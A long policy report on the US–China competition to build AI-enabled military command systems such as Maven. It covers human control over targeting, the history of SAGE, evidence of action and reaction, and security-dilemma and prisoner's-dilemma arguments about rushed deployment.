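# The race between states to build AI-enabled military command centres, and whether agreement or verification could restrain it

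## What is an AI-enabled command and decision centre?

Command and control is the military term for the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander directs forces. Shanahan's *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* adopts the American definition, "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over the forces given to that commander for a mission. For a long time the equipment was telephones, radios and a map on which staff officers marked positions. An AI-enabled command system gives part of the staff's work to artificial intelligence, which combines data, nominates targets, proposes plans or passes on orders. Most of what is new is software that many headquarters share over a network, though there are also physical command centres with rooms full of screens.

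The United States, China and other military powers are watching one another as they build these systems, which raises the question of whether they could agree to hold back. This report uses three terms from nuclear diplomacy to discuss that question. Arms control means agreed limits on the possession, deployment or use of military capabilities. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, reduces misunderstanding without limiting military capabilities.

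### One decision, step by step

The best public descriptions are of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, which American forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives enough detail to follow a decision from start to finish. Suppose the decision concerns a mobile missile launcher that has just parked beside a warehouse.

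The centre first takes in drone video, satellite images, radar returns, intercepted signals and written reports. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East drew on 179 sources, and the number has grown since. Many of these sources use incompatible formats, so the software converts the data and puts everything on one map, along with the positions of friendly forces. Staff used to do this by hand, sometimes carrying printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that his people spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

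Computer-vision models then search the imagery. When a model detects the launcher, a yellow box appears around it on an analyst's screen, and the analyst confirms or rejects the label. The launcher can now go on a target list. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that commanders can generate these lists by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank the entries by strategic importance.

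The next step is to draft courses of action, the military term for candidate plans that set out who attacks, with what, by which route and in what order. A recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft and missiles within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. A language model (a model trained on large amounts of text that answers requests in ordinary prose) can help an analyst work out what the enemy intends, look for patterns across thousands of earlier detections, and draft plans. A person chooses and approves a plan, and the order goes out through the same interface. Sensors monitor the strike, and the damage reports are used to produce a new target list (within minutes, according to Klare).

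The times in the table are invented, to show the shape of the change.

| Step | Staff working by hand | With an AI-enabled command system |
|---|---|---|
| Find the launcher in the imagery | 180 minutes | 1 minute |
| Match it with other sensors and friendly positions | 60 minutes | 1 minute |
| Draft options for a strike | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| Commander reviews and approves | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
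| Send the order | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Total | 290 minutes | 9 minutes |

In the left-hand column, people handle the evidence for nearly five hours. Most of that is drudgery, but it gives several people a chance to notice something wrong with the warehouse. In the right-hand column, the only human attention is an analyst's glance at a label and five minutes from the commander. Those five minutes are more than half of the remaining time, so anyone who wants a faster cycle will try to shorten them next.

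Published measurements suggest that the invented numbers are plausible. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) cites public reports that processing satellite images for strike recommendations once took 12 hours and now takes less than a minute. A series of US Air Force experiments called DASH compared software with human staff on simulated planning problems. In the third round, in autumn 2025, people needed about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the software took under a minute and that 97 percent of the plans from the best of several teams' tools were viable. Breaking Defense (2026) reported more cautiously that at least one of the algorithms was faster and less error-prone than the humans.

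The second round had gone less well. Human staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the software wrote ten in roughly eight seconds, but some of the ten would not have worked. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools, and the third round suggests that better software can reduce the error rate. But if a competent officer in a real headquarters needed five minutes to check each plan properly, checking all ten would take 50 minutes, about three times as long as the human staff spent writing theirs. The headquarters would have to accept that delay or skip some of the checks.

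### When approval falls short of control

In this report, human control requires that a person with enough time, information and authority makes a given decision. A rule that an officer must press a button before each strike does little to ensure that the officer has all three.

Time is the easiest of the conditions to observe. CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before and an average of about one every 86 seconds. Officers may have spent longer than that on a given target, since many work in parallel. Planners can also study a fixed site for months before a war, but not a launcher that appeared that morning.

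Information is harder, because the approving officer sees what the software has selected. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that commanders now judge what a machine has prioritised, where they once judged unfiltered data. An officer can reject a bad option on the screen but cannot choose a good one that never appeared there. Studying the screen carefully also doesn't reveal an error in the database behind it. On 28 February 2026 an American missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare writes that, according to a preliminary military assessment, intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. It is unclear whether AI contributed, and officials told the *New York Times* that human error was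 the more likely cause. The case is relevant either way, because outdated and current entries look equally reliable once the software has combined them into a single picture.

Officers can also lose authority when earlier choices and the software shape their decisions. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, describes agency in these systems as distributed over many people, places and networked machines. Engineers may settle what counts as a target type years before an operation, and the officer on duty inherits their choice. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, on autonomous weapons, argues that human input at these earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use, and that machines may therefore have to run at human speed. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems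 in Military Targeting*, worry that over-reliance on the software (automation bias) can turn the human into a "passive approver".

CSIS, however, maintains that Maven speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour, and the International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that well-designed decision aids may reduce harm to civilians. Both could be right if staff used the time saved to study fewer targets more carefully. The disagreement is largely about how commanders use that time, and the tenfold rise in targets suggests that in Iran much of it went into handling more targets.

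### Decision support, autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Most of the launcher example describes a decision-support system, software that informs or recommends a military decision that a person formally takes. Such software can describe a situation, forecast what an enemy will do or recommend an action. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting objectives, choosing targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Decision support can be used in any of these phases, though its use in setting objectives is still mostly aspirational. When the software is wrong, it causes harm only if a person believes its output and acts on it.

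An autonomous weapon operates only in the attack phase. The ICRC (2026) defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Its sensors trigger the strike when something matches a general target profile, so the user cannot know in advance exactly whom or what it will hit, or when or where. It does not have to contain any AI, and some definitions include landmines.

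The same system can be a decision-support tool in one mode and an autonomous weapon in another. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire at the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system has to be classified by how a force configures and uses it, not by its hardware. Inspectors would therefore need to know how a system is configured and used in order to classify it.

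Nuclear command and control is a separate category because of the weapons it governs, however automated it is. It consists of the warning, communication and authorisation systems through which a state manages its nuclear weapons and orders their use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of about 250 components for the American system. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the system's task as "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, in any conditions, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without that order. These requirements conflict, since anything that makes launch more certain tends to make a mistaken launch easier. One safeguard is to use two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such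 as radar and infrared satellites, to judge whether an attack is under way.

Decision-support software can help interpret warning data or prepare plans within nuclear command and control without having any role in the launch order. American policy allows this. The 2022 review of nuclear policy committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. A policy statement in the defence law for 2025 says that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate" human decisions while keeping a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service reports that Pentagon officials have discussed integrating nuclear and conventional command networks,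 so a boundary that is clear on paper may be much less clear in the networks themselves.

### Why commanders want it

Militaries hope these centres will give them decision advantage, the ability to understand a situation and act on it faster or better than an opponent. The usual explanation is a cycle devised by the American air force officer John Boyd: observe, orient, decide, act. The side that completes the cycle first changes the situation while the other is still assessing the old one, so the slower side's orders arrive too late to fit the facts. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the Iran war, said that AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

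States also want these centres to help them process more data and reduce staff costs. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery, and armed forces collect far more than Maxar does. According to CSIS, an American corps using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people in its cell compared with more than 2,000 in the older one.

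Shanahan, a retired air force general who worked on Project Maven and favours the technology, is among those who say speed can be oversold. He thinks AI in command is worth having only if it makes outcomes significantly better, and he expects an AI "gold rush" to produce tools for problems nobody has defined. Matei and Reed cite research in which more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse, which is an argument for good filtering. They also warn that senior commanders who can watch every skirmish may be tempted to start running each one.

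### SAGE, the same ambition in the 1950s

None of these hopes is new. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, and the United States found that it had almost no defence against a bomber carrying one. George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a committee on the problem. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the committee saw that radar cannot see over the horizon, so a bomber could slip between the widely spaced stations by flying low for only about a tenth of its journey. The remedy was to build many radars close together, but then somebody had to combine all their signals while the aircraft were still in the air.

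Valley wanted a central computer that could keep pace with events. The manufacturers he telephoned thought he was a crackpot, but he found a half-built computer on his own campus. In a test in September 1950, a radar at Hanscom Field in Massachusetts detected a passing aircraft and sent the signal by telephone line to the computer, which displayed the result on its monitor. This test led to a network called the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. By its full deployment in 1963, SAGE had hundreds of radars, 24 direction centres and 3 combat centres, and had cost more than the Manhattan Project, according to MITRE's *The SAGE Story*. A speaker in the *SAGE Talk Transcript* warns that in a mass raid, fast bombers could arrive before anyone had worked out their tracks, and then "it would be too late to act", an argument that would be familiar in defence ministries today.

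By 1957, while the United States was still building SAGE, the Soviet Union had developed an intercontinental missile that could reach the United States in under thirty minutes. By the time SAGE was fully working, the main threat had shifted from aircraft to missiles. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* describes the system's value by then as questionable, although some sites ran until 1982.

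SAGE already had the sensors, the fused picture and the computer that helped direct weapons, but it processed only radar tracks and similar data, for one mission. It could not handle material for which programmers could not write rules. Machine-learning models learn from examples, so they can pick out a launcher in a photograph even though nobody could write a complete rule for what a launcher looks like from above. Language models extend this to reports, intentions and plans, the part of staff work that had always needed human readers. In what is probably a rough estimate, an unnamed American intelligence official cited by CSIS credits computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain.

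The newer methods also fail differently. Blanchard and Bruun note that AI can go wrong in ways its users can hardly predict or perceive, and that the fault is sometimes discovered only after serious harm. A SAGE programmer could, in principle, trace a false track to a line of code. An officer who receives a well-written plan that includes the wrong sensor needs enough knowledge of sensors and enough time to notice the error.

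## What have rival militaries built, and are they reacting to each other?

The United States has put one AI-enabled command system into wide use and is struggling to finish a much larger one. China is trying to buy software that would do many of the same jobs, though outsiders cannot tell how much of it works. It is hard to find a purchase that either country made because of something the other had built, even though officials and journalists often describe the two as racing.

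### What the United States has fielded

Maven began in 2017 as a way to find objects in drone footage. It was meant to help tired analysts, who missed things when they stared at a screen for 16 hours a day, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, cited in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every American combatant command was using the system by March 2026. (These 11 headquarters run American operations around the world.) *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its units in October.

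James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that the number of Maven Smart System users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes him as saying that "everybody wants this". The figure measures access, so a planner who opens Maven to check the weather presumably counts the same as an officer who uses it to choose targets.

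The Pentagon signed a five-year, $480 million contract with the software company Palantir in May 2024, and a year later raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September, which would give it its own line in the defence budget. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) cites Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, as saying that status is about as permanent as a Pentagon programme can get.

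The war with Iran was the system's largest test. DefenseScoop reported that on 11 March 2026, when American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets, Admiral Cooper said AI tools could turn work that once took hours or days "into seconds". In the same remarks, he said humans would always decide what to shoot and when. His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, described a more modest role in comments carried by Jewish World Review. He said the software did the initial screening of incoming data so that human analysts could concentrate on verification and harder analysis.

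Stanley later credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, roughly a third of the 1,000 struck on the first day. The difference suggests that the first day's strikes relied heavily on target lists drawn up before the war. None of the official statements separates the software's contribution from that of the aircraft, the missiles and the months of preparation.

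A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon's public demonstration of Maven was an "extended Palantir commercial", and that viewers would wrongly conclude that AI was running the war. The official distinguished a platform that gives commanders a shared picture from one through which they direct forces. Maven has mostly provided a shared picture, with target nominations that humans review. The official thought that programme-of-record status could push it towards becoming a platform for directing forces, and called that "a big deal".

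### The larger network, and the plans for 2026

The United States has wanted a full command network since 2019. Its plan, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, is meant to link the sensors, weapons and headquarters of every American service, and eventually those of allies. In his memo, Feinberg made AI-enabled decision-making the "cornerstone" of the plan and asked officials to consider moving Maven into it.

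Progress has been poor. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, found that after six years the Pentagon still had no framework for deciding what belonged in the programme or for measuring how far it had got. A senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now regard the programme's first slogan, "every sensor-to-every shooter", as unrealistic and unhelpful. In many operations centres, analysts still read data off one screen and type it into another system. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have their own project. Secrecy rules stop them from sharing data that the others need, and the officials the auditors interviewed knew of nobody working on a solution. The Army intends to equip 11 divisions and four corps with its own new command system by fiscal year 2032, but ExecutiveGov reports that the Army has neither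 a full schedule nor an estimate of the total cost.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to speed up the military's AI work with a strategy that the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department, issued on 9 January. He ordered seven projects, each under a single accountable leader, with first demonstrations within six months. The one closest to command is Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). Hegseth also wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and set up a monthly board that can waive internal rules that cause delays.

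On 1 May the Department of War announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense explains that some accounts give seven because Oracle joined later the same day. The agreements bring the models onto the networks where officers plan operations, but they are not evidence that any headquarters yet relies on those models to draft a plan, and the public has no way to find out.

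On 13 November, the Pentagon changed the name of its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which supports Maven, to the Super Intelligence Office. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), existing programmes continue as before.

### China's wish list

Chinese leaders describe the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) as three overlapping phases. Mechanisation supplied modern ships, tanks and aircraft, and informatisation linked them with data networks. In the current phase, "intelligentisation", AI automates operations and supports decisions. Chinese strategists expect this to lead to what they call "intelligentised warfare". Some Chinese military writers imagine software at the centre of such warfare, a "command brain" that would monitor the whole battle and propose, or even coordinate, what the forces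 do.

There is evidence that the PLA wants many of the parts of a command brain, but no good public evidence that one exists. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to select and translate the requests from a larger collection, then read a large subset themselves and checked it against the Chinese.

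One notice was for a system that would display major events at home and abroad and predict how they would develop. Another was for a way to coordinate several AI models working on video, images, speech and text, which is perhaps the closest in the collection to a command brain. A third was for software to match intelligence from many sources by target location, and a fourth was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, the early steps in the missile launcher example. A few covered damage assessment.

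The budgets were mostly small and the deadlines short, often three to six months. Probasco and her colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is prototyping, trying many cheap systems and expecting some to fail. The PLA also aimed the notices at commercial firms that had not worked with the military before, because China's state defence conglomerates have struggled with this kind of technology.

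The collection is good evidence of what the PLA wants, but only weak evidence that it has working systems. The 9,000 figure covers robots, virtual-reality equipment and much else besides command software, and the authors deliberately did not count requests by type. They could not find out which proposals led to a working product. The original notices are no longer online and the authors withheld citations because of their sensitivity, so other researchers cannot easily check the authors' interpretation.

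The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, found that PLA notices mentioning the Chinese language model DeepSeek became more frequent through 2025 (Taipei Times, 2025). But China also has problems that a better model would not solve. In *China's AI Arsenal*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, the CSET researchers Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) point out that the PLA has little combat experience and lacks much of the data that military AI needs, such as classified imagery of foreign equipment or the electronic signatures of radars. They nevertheless expect rapid experiments to keep the gap between the two militaries narrow.

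### Ukraine, NATO and Russia

Ukraine has less money than either of them and more recent experience of fighting an equal opponent. Its Delta system puts reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on a shared digital map, and Probasco and her colleagues list it with Maven as an example of AI-enabled decision support. Outside observers have paid more attention to Ukraine's drones, some of which carry AI modules costing $100 to $200 that keep them on target when jamming cuts off the operator. These are closer to autonomous weapons than to command systems, but they add to the video and targets that a headquarters has to manage.

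In 2025, NATO bought a version of Maven from Palantir for its operational headquarters in Belgium instead of developing its own system. The purchase reduced the risk that American and European officers would use incompatible maps, but tied the alliance more closely to a single American supplier.

Russia opened a National Defence Management Centre in Moscow in 2014. It has a large hall of screens, but there is little solid public evidence about how much AI it uses. Russia, like Ukraine, makes drones in very large numbers, though a military can command a large drone force in quite old-fashioned ways.

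### Does either side give the other as its reason?

Two armies with more sensor data than their analysts can process would buy similar software even if neither had heard of the other, so similar systems do not prove copying. Better evidence would be a document citing a rival's system as the reason for a purchase, or a feature useful only against that rival.

American documents fall short of this. In the January strategy Hegseth wrote of an "AI arms race" and of staying ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries", but the public text names no rival country, though there is also a classified annex. He said the race was fuelled by the speed of commercial innovation in America's own private sector. The 30-day deadline follows from that, because it starts when a company releases a model. If OpenAI or Google releases models more often, the Pentagon has to move faster, whatever the PLA is doing.

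The joint command programme has similar origins. GAO traces it to worries that most units could not get enough data to act on large numbers of targets, and that the services kept building systems that could not exchange data with one another. The Pentagon's command strategy also includes the fear of falling behind other nations as one of several reasons.

Other sources state the link with China more strongly. *Army Leaders Embrace AI for Command Decisions as Pentagon Accelerates Technology Race*, a Military.com article from October 2025, calls Chinese investment the main force behind the American effort. Its evidence is a Pentagon report on what China hopes to field by 2030. The report shows that American officials are watching China, but the article cites no American decision that Chinese progress caused. In March 2026 the US intelligence community called China "the most capable competitor"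 in AI, according to The Cipher Brief. China clearly helps American officials justify moving quickly, but the public record does not connect a particular Chinese command system to a particular American one.

The evidence of reaction is stronger on the Chinese side, though the PLA is reacting to something broader than Maven. The PLA's "core operational concept", multi-domain precision warfare, is to use AI and networked sensors to find the weak points in an enemy's military system, and then strike them precisely with whatever forces are best placed, on land, at sea, in the air, in space or in cyberspace. The Pentagon's annual reports on China date the concept to 2021, two years after the American joint programme began. Both the concept and the programme depend on connecting sensors and weapons across all the services. Bresnick and his colleagues found PLA requests that looked "strikingly similar"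 to the American programme.

The dates are consistent with imitation but do not prove it. Xi Jinping was already calling for an "intelligent" military in 2017. China's related theory of "system destruction warfare", which aims to paralyse an enemy by hitting its communications, sensors and command posts, also predates the American programme. The newer concept adds a faster way to find those targets.

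The American programme is mainly about getting America's own forces to share data, while the Chinese one gives as much weight to breaking up the opponent's network. The PLA could therefore respond to American progress without copying it. Suppose the United States links 50 previously separate headquarters. Each can now use the others' sensors, but an attack on a few shared links or data centres may cut many of them off from those sensors at once. A Chinese planner then has a stronger reason to buy software that finds those links, and an American planner who learns of the software has a reason to add backups and make decisions faster, before the links fail. The campaign against Iran shows the threat in practice. *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*, by Nimra Javed for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, notes that the White House's list of targets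 struck in the campaign's first 38 days includes 2,000 command-and-control centres.

The procurement notices are consistent with this account. Probasco and her colleagues found repeated requests for tools to detect ships and submarines and to counter satellites, which are areas of American strength. An army preparing only for border clashes would have little need for so many of these tools. But American submarines and satellites were a problem for China long before anyone connected them to Maven, and China would want these tools even if no American headquarters used AI.

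### Reasons that would remain without a rival

Several pressures come from inside each country. Bresnick and colleagues report that Chinese leaders do not trust their own officers and fear that inexperienced commanders would be overwhelmed in a fast-moving conflict. Software that recommends decisions looks like a solution, and a central picture of the battle lets senior leaders watch their subordinates. The fear of being overwhelmed depends on facing a capable enemy, but the distrust would remain even if the United States abandoned Maven. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study of 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, also found an external motive. Chinese defence experts saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, and many worried that the PLA was behind.

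Companies also have a commercial interest in these systems. Emelia Probasco told DefenseScoop that Palantir probably wanted programme-of-record status, which she imagined was "pretty good for business". She also thinks Maven has grown because its users like it. The former defence official warned that if all the other platforms came to run on Maven, the Pentagon would be locked in for a decade. China uses subsidies and tax breaks to draw civilian technology firms into defence work, which gives those firms a reason to keep looking for military customers.

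Domestic politics can work against the supposed race. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier AI models on classified American networks. Its talks with the Pentagon broke down when it refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The department then designated it a supply-chain risk, a label historically kept for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington institute, told The Cipher Brief that treating American laboratories this way was a "strategic gift to Beijing". A government that cared only about outpacing China would probably have tried harder to keep one of the leading suppliers, though Hegseth's defenders could reply that a supplier who limits how commanders use its product is a military handicap.

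Militaries are also responding to wars already under way. Mazol linked the doubling of Maven's users to the war with Iran, and Stanley said the campaign had shifted his attention from targeting, where he thought the system was already very good, to supply chains for a fight lasting 90 or 180 days. The PLA is studying other countries' wars too, and in one notice it asked for software that could rapidly translate Ukrainian documents.

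If one side stopped tomorrow, the other would probably slow down but not stop. American commanders would still have too much imagery, Palantir would still have a contract, and the Chinese leadership would still doubt its officers. Rivalry probably matters most to the pace and the choice of targets, including how much testing each side skips, how soon it deploys the software, and whose submarines it trains the software to find.

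### Secrecy and sales talk

Much of what the public knows comes from people who have a commercial interest in these systems or a reason to keep them secret. When DefenseScoop asked the 11 combatant commands how the change in Maven's status would affect them, most said little or referred the questions to the Pentagon, which declined to comment on grounds of operational security. Palantir also referred questions to the Pentagon. Hegseth was posting videos of strikes on Iran at the time, and the former defence official said that anyone so worried about secrecy would not do that. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a letter complaining that the department was not telling Congress or the public how it used its AI tools. After the Super Intelligence Office got its new name and website, experts asked it to publish the kind of information its predecessor had supplied, according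 to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

The claims that become public tend to make the technology sound impressive. Stanley called the results of Maven "magic on the battlefield", and GovCIO Media's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances* quotes Cooper on hitting targets at "the speed of thought". Commanders want to impress enemies and win budgets, and vendors gain when customers believe that a rival is ahead. Bresnick and colleagues think Chinese state media's excited reports about new unmanned vehicles may oversell them. Carlos Perez, a cybersecurity executive, told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models it has not made public, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than it looks.

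Foreign intelligence agencies know more than journalists do, but they also have to judge whether such claims are true. Suppose a planner in Beijing hears an American admiral say that work that used to take days now takes seconds. China may lose a war if it ignores a true claim, whereas acting on a false one wastes some money. Many planners would choose to act. An exaggerated claim can therefore produce a real response, even when the system it describes still depends on somebody retyping data from one screen to another.

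### Is it an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security in Washington argued that military competition in AI is not an arms race. Scholars usually reserve that term for rivals who respond to each other by building up forces or budgets abnormally fast, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. Scharre argued that military spending on AI was far too small a share of defence budgets to qualify. He also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like the computer than the battleship, so an army that adopts it may simply be modernising. He still worried that states afraid of falling behind would field systems before testing them properly, and that combat might become too fast for humans to control.

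The figures for command systems still support him on spending. The Pentagon requested a little over $1.4 billion for the joint command programme in fiscal year 2025, less than 0.2 percent of a defence budget of roughly $850 billion. Maven's five-year ceiling is smaller than that one-year request. The programme's reported cost may be unreliable, because GAO found that the Pentagon had not settled what belongs in it. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be under 2 percent of the budget. No comparable figure exists for China, where most of the published requests were small.

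Money may be the wrong thing to measure. Britain could not double its fleet without paying for twice as many ships, but the Pentagon doubled the number of people using Maven in nine months without building a second Maven. More users do require more computing power. Mazol called the shortage of secure computing one of the department's biggest challenges, and has asked Congress to fund government-owned data centres. But rivals in software can also compete on how quickly they put new models into use. For example, two states might each spend a steady $1 billion a year on command software and test each new model for 12 months before giving it to commanders. If one cuts the period to six months, the other cuts it to three, and the first then cuts it to one, the first will have removed 11 months of testing and the second nine, with no change in either budget.

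Hegseth's strategy reads like a plan for this kind of contest. He told the department to treat cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That is close to the trade-off that Scharre feared. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026), an essay published by the US National Defense University, argues that acting quickly with AI brings more advantage than waiting for the slow development of international norms. Bresnick and colleagues expect the competition to depend on which military can deploy and improve its systems faster, and think any technical lead is likely to be short. The PLA's deadlines of three to six months suggest that it is in a hurry too, although a short deadline for a cheap prototype is weak evidence of how long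 the PLA would test a system before relying on it in war.

Higher spending could also appear outside the AI budget. Javed argues that software that finds more targets creates pressure to buy more missiles to hit them. After the Iran war, the US Navy asked for a 1,200 percent increase in Tomahawk cruise missile production. Javed concedes that there is no evidence the targeting software caused the request, and a long bombing campaign would have depleted missile stocks anyway.

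On the public evidence, "arms race" in Scharre's sense is too strong a term, because neither side's budgets nor its purchases visibly follow the other's. "Race" is fair for what the Pentagon has told its own staff to do, and probably for what the PLA is attempting. Diplomats who tried to cap spending or count systems would leave most of this race unaddressed, because it is reducing the time that officers and engineers have to find mistakes.

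## Why would each state speed up when both might prefer a slower pace?

A state may rush its command software into service because it fears that a rival will do so first, even if both would rather take longer. This is usually called a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another less secure, so both arm. Scharre sees the military competition in AI this way, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026).

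The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states can rarely protect themselves without alarming others, whereas private citizens can put bars on their windows and alarm only criminals. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, Britain saw it as a weapon that could only be aimed at Britain. The two governments could both feel threatened even if neither wanted a war.

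### Offence, defence and software

Jervis argued that how severe the security dilemma is depends on two things, which combine to give four possible worlds. The first is whether offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. If a dollar of defence can offset more than a dollar of offence, each side can answer a build-up with a smaller one, and the competition settles down. The second is whether other states can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. If they can, a peaceful state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours, and an aggressor's purchases reveal its intentions.

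| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive postures look the same | Doubly dangerous | Security dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
| Offensive and defensive postures look different | No security dilemma; aggression is possible, but gives warning | Doubly stable |

Command software almost certainly belongs in the top row. A program that finds mobile missile launchers could help stop an attack on an American base or help the United States carry out a surprise attack. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at", and that is truer of Maven than of most weapons. Even SAGE is hard to classify, because it both gave warning of bombers and helped to shoot them down. Jervis counts warning systems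 as purely defensive, but he classes the defence of cities against nuclear attack as mainly offensive, since a state that could stop retaliation could more safely strike first.

Some military uses of AI reveal more about a state's intentions than others. Jervis suggested that a state could show peaceful intentions by giving up research on hunting submarines, since a rival relies on its missile submarines to be able to retaliate. A state could similarly decline to train its software to find those submarines. But the rival would have to trust the state's claim that it had done so, and the PLA repeatedly sought submarine detection in its procurement notices.

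It is unclear whether AI-enabled command centres favour the attacker or the defender. Better surveillance helps a defender see an attack forming, and Ukraine has used Delta mainly to defend itself. But the data centres and links that headquarters share are tempting targets for a first strike, which favours the attacker. American forces struck many command centres in Iran, but they had a much stronger air force, so those strikes are poor evidence about a war between equals, where both sides could hit such targets.

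Leaders' beliefs about the balance can matter more than the actual balance. Before 1914 most European governments thought that the next war would be short and that whoever moved first would win. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, and Jervis argues that if they had known, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than the enemy's territory. An admiral who boasts of acting faster than the enemy can react may persuade a rival, rightly or wrongly, that it lives in the doubly dangerous world.

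### A game with two command systems

A simple game shows how two states can reach an outcome neither wanted. Each chooses between a deliberate command system, which has been tested for a year and gives officers time to check its output, and a fast one, which skips most of the testing and checking. They choose at the same time and only once. The payoffs are invented numbers that measure how good each outcome is for a state, with our state's listed first.

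| | Rival is deliberate | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| We are deliberate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| We are fast | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival is deliberate, a state gets a payoff of 5 by being fast and 3 by being deliberate. If its rival is fast, it gets 1 by being fast and 0 by being deliberate. Each state does better by being fast whatever the other does, so both choose fast and get 1, when they could have had 3 each by both being deliberate. This situation is known as the prisoner's dilemma. A rival's promise to be deliberate does not help, because a state that believes the promise gains most by breaking its own.

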